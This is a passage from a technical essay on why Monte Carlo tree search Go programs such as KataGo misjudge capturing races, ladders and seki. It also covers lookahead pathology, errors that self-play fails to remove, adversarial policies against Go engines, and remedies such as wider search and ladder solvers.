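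Poor evaluation only partly explains UCT's weakness in chess. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), by the same three researchers, reports that even with a high-quality evaluation function, UCT did badly against a shallow exhaustive search. AlphaZero later mastered chess with a search from the same family, so a strong enough network can help such a search avoid most traps.

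The blind spots in Go are better described as deep traps, which are rarer than shallow traps but harder to search. Ramanujan and colleagues thought shallow traps highly unlikely in Go, because the result depends on territory across the whole board and games rarely end abruptly. That fairly describes ordinary positions, but capturing a ring or a 30-stone ladder decides a game almost as completely as checkmate, and proving the capture usually takes more than seven moves.

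### Why races are harder than ladders

A ladder is a long sequence of moves with few options at each turn. A capturing race can be just as long with many more options at each turn, because a player can fill the liberties in any order.

Suppose two groups have eight outside liberties each, share none and have no eyes. The player to move captures on move 15. There are eight choices for the first move, eight for the reply, then seven and seven, and so on, which gives 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion move orders. But the position depends only on which liberties the players have filled, so the race has only about 24,000 distinct positions.

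The tree search in Wu's 2020 paper makes a separate copy of a position for each move order that reaches it. After six moves, each position has 36 copies. If the search spread its playouts evenly over the liberties, a million playouts would cover the first seven moves of the race and part of the eighth. A search that merged the copies could examine every position in the race with 24,000 playouts.

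Each copy also has its own playout count and average, so a result found in one doesn't update the other 35. Programs can store a position's network evaluation and reuse it, and Wu assumed that ELF saved roughly 20% of its evaluations this way. Reuse reduces the computation a playout needs, but the search still has to run the playout.

Assuming that playouts spread evenly over the liberties is pessimistic. If the policy network puts nearly all its prior on one liberty per turn, about 15 playouts read the race to the end, and the result also holds for other orders of filling the liberties. But at every turn, either player may play elsewhere, start a ko or find a move that gains a liberty, and the search has to examine the copies of a position to find which ones contain such an exception.

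Merging also stops being enough as races get longer, because a race with 20 liberties on each side has about 270 billion distinct positions. A person can instead count each side's liberties and compare the two numbers. In MKyle's thread, Bill Spight described counting liberties as a kind of reading in which one side plays all the moves. The other sequences are equivalent, so there is no need to read them.

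### What older programs show

Go programs had trouble with capturing races before they had value networks. Those programs evaluated new positions with rollouts, which are fast, partly random games that AlphaGo Zero does not use. Their errors came from a different source, but their search was similar, so they give independent evidence about what search can repair.

In *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, Huang and Müller tested ten leading programs of 2012 and 2013 on 9 by 9 boards. They distinguished positions that a stronger search can solve from positions that need better rollouts, and suggested that races and seki need better rollouts. In a seki, rollouts often play the move that gets the player's own stones captured.

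Researchers tested Go programs on 33 seki positions and found that increasing the playouts from 1,000 to 128,000 "just slightly helps". Aya was the exception, improving from 27 correct answers to 32. Four programs with a lot of Go knowledge in their rollouts solved between 30 and 33 positions at their best, while Fuego, whose rollouts had no seki knowledge, failed about half. According to the researchers, when the rollouts misplay the crucial moves, the correct answer reaches the root of the tree much too late.

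A second test contained 15 positions in which White had two groups that were safe with competent play but could die in a rollout. If each group survives 60% of the time, both survive in only 36% of rollouts, so the search rates a position White is winning as lost for White. Black was losing all 15 positions, but Fuego always estimated Black's chances at above 30%, even with 128,000 playouts. Most programs did better when the researchers made one of the groups solid, which left only one fight for the search to resolve.

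Graf, Schaefers and Platzner, in *On Semeai Detection in Monte-Carlo Go*, used positions from the same collection. In one, White could win both capturing races, but their program Gomorra wrongly rated Black as winning after 128,000 playouts. The final scores of the playouts formed four clusters, corresponding to different outcomes of the two races, and the average mixed these outcomes. They used the clusters to locate the races on the board but had not yet built this method into the search, so it is unknown whether it makes a program stronger.

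These tests used much smaller boards and much weaker programs than KataGo, but they support the main point about the value network, that improving the evaluation helps more than adding playouts when the evaluation is wrong in the same way throughout a fight.

### Whether search can make an error worse

Search favours moves with high estimates, and some estimates are high by mistake. Suppose 20 moves are equally good, and the network's estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.19 too high on average. If the errors are independent from one position to the next, further playouts of that move return lower values and the search switches to other moves. If the network overrates a whole type of position, further playouts repeat the mistake. A program whose network rates its ring-shaped groups as permanently safe would then prefer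 lines in which it gets one.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether more search can lead to worse decisions even without such a bias. They generated 500 artificial games for each combination of settings, and knew whether every position in them was won or lost. The critical rate was the probability that each move other than the designated right one would lose. They ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 playouts.

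When every alternative lost, more search led to worse decisions in all the settings tested. At a critical rate of 0.9, this happened mainly in games with many moves per position and with a large exploration bonus. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Search repairs only some of these errors partly because it averages evaluations. Suppose each player has two moves per turn, and in a won position exactly one of them keeps the win. Deep in the tree, about two-thirds of the positions with a given player to move are won for that player, whether the starting position was won or lost. A search that spreads its playouts evenly therefore gets nearly the same average for a winning move and a losing one, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

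The proof covers only an extreme case. For a search of 100 playouts, it requires an exploration constant of about 330, although the experiments found the effect at much lower values. Chess positions often have a high critical rate, above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the sample, but Nguyen and Ramanujan did not test for the effect in a real game and leave open whether it occurs in one.

In Go, the evidence mostly suggests that longer search helps. Tseng and colleagues found that attackers' win rates fell as KataGo's playouts increased, and the ladder and added-stone tests showed the same trend. But Leela Zero's network 45 in xela's test and KataGo in one of Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles both abandoned a correct move as the search went on. So a longer search can make a particular decision worse, though there is no sign that it makes Go programs weaker overall.

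### Errors that both sides share

Self-play may not remove such errors, even though a player who finds a weakness wins more games. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* explains that this guarantee can fail when strengths are not transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one and loses to another. For example, the attacker that beat KataGo lost to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat, although some researchers had argued that non-transitivity matters less as players get stronger.

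In *Leela Zero Stuck*, Spight gave the simpler reason that two players with the same blindness have trouble learning from each other. He added that people have this problem too. A network that overrates its ring plays against a copy that also overrates it and so doesn't attack it.

Most self-play results then match the network's mistaken evaluation. Suppose a ring appears in one self-play game in a thousand, and the opponent captures it in one in a hundred of those games. A network that gives the ring a 99% chance of surviving predicts the results of self-play correctly. At those rates, the 4.2 million games in the 19-day training run in Wu's paper would include about 4,200 rings and 42 captures. Spight also pointed out that win percentages between 0% and 100% make sense only if players make mistakes, since perfect play has only one result. The network's 99% reflects how often its training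 opponents fail to capture the ring.

The policy network can make these errors harder for search to repair. For example, a refutation may have a prior of 0.01 and a value estimate that is 0.2 too low. In a training search of 1,000 playouts, PUCT alone would give it about one playout. If the policy network learned from that result, the move's prior would fall towards 0.001, and later searches would need 33,000 playouts to try it. KataGo's training removes such moves from the policy target altogether.

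Wu noticed part of this problem in informal tests, where a good move that got a playout only because of the random noise could receive a negative first estimate and then no further search. He therefore guarantees each tried move at the root a minimum number of playouts, √(2 × prior × total playouts). For this refutation, that is four or five, which is enough if the proof is three moves away but not if it is thirty.

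Self-play can still expose an error, for instance when a losing player gambles on a ladder it has not read out. But in *Leela Zero Stuck*, kwhyte noted that early networks often ran a ladder part of the way and then played elsewhere, which ended badly whether or not the ladder worked. The network learns little about the ladder itself from such games.

The problem extends beyond KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes separate work by Timbers and colleagues, who trained an attacker against a replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 playouts.

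### Matching remedies to causes

If a move's prior is too low, the search can look more widely. The analysis settings that Wu recommended, as listed by Cassandra in Fairbairn's thread, raise the exploration constant to 1.5 and flatten the priors, so that 0.01 becomes roughly 0.015, among other changes. With the 0.2 penalty from Wu's paper, a move with an original prior of 0.01 gets its first playout after about 80 playouts instead of 330. If it looks 0.2 worse than the favourite, it gets about 110 playouts out of a million instead of 54. These settings also spend more playouts on bad moves, which is acceptable in analysis but may weaken play in a match. For added stones, Lan and colleagues improved the priors by averaging over two move orders, which addresses a cause that wider search only works around.

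If the value network misjudges a narrow line of play, the program can calculate the result. KataGo's ladder routine does this before the search begins, so proving a 60-move ladder takes no playouts.

If a line of play has many branches, merging repeated positions saves playouts, and counting liberties saves more. Both work best in simple races. When eyes, kos and fights elsewhere affect the liberty count, the program needs either a better value network or, in a small enclosed area, an exact solver.

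Positions that self-play doesn't produce have to come from somewhere else. Wu added positions with rings by hand, and for problem 120, most positions came from human analysis. Tseng and colleagues used attackers, which can find errors that no person has described.

countingtls posted a professional game between Ueno Asami and Fujisawa Rina in which Ueno, playing Black, cut at K14. According to the post, programs needed more than 10,000 playouts to prefer the cut and millions to show that a white group was in danger. Another user found that the strongest KataGo network of the time preferred K14 after only 25 playouts. This user disagreed with countingtls about the outcome and doubted that Black could kill the group. The user had asked for the game record to prepare a training position, and pointed out that the real blind spot is sometimes several moves deeper in the search tree.
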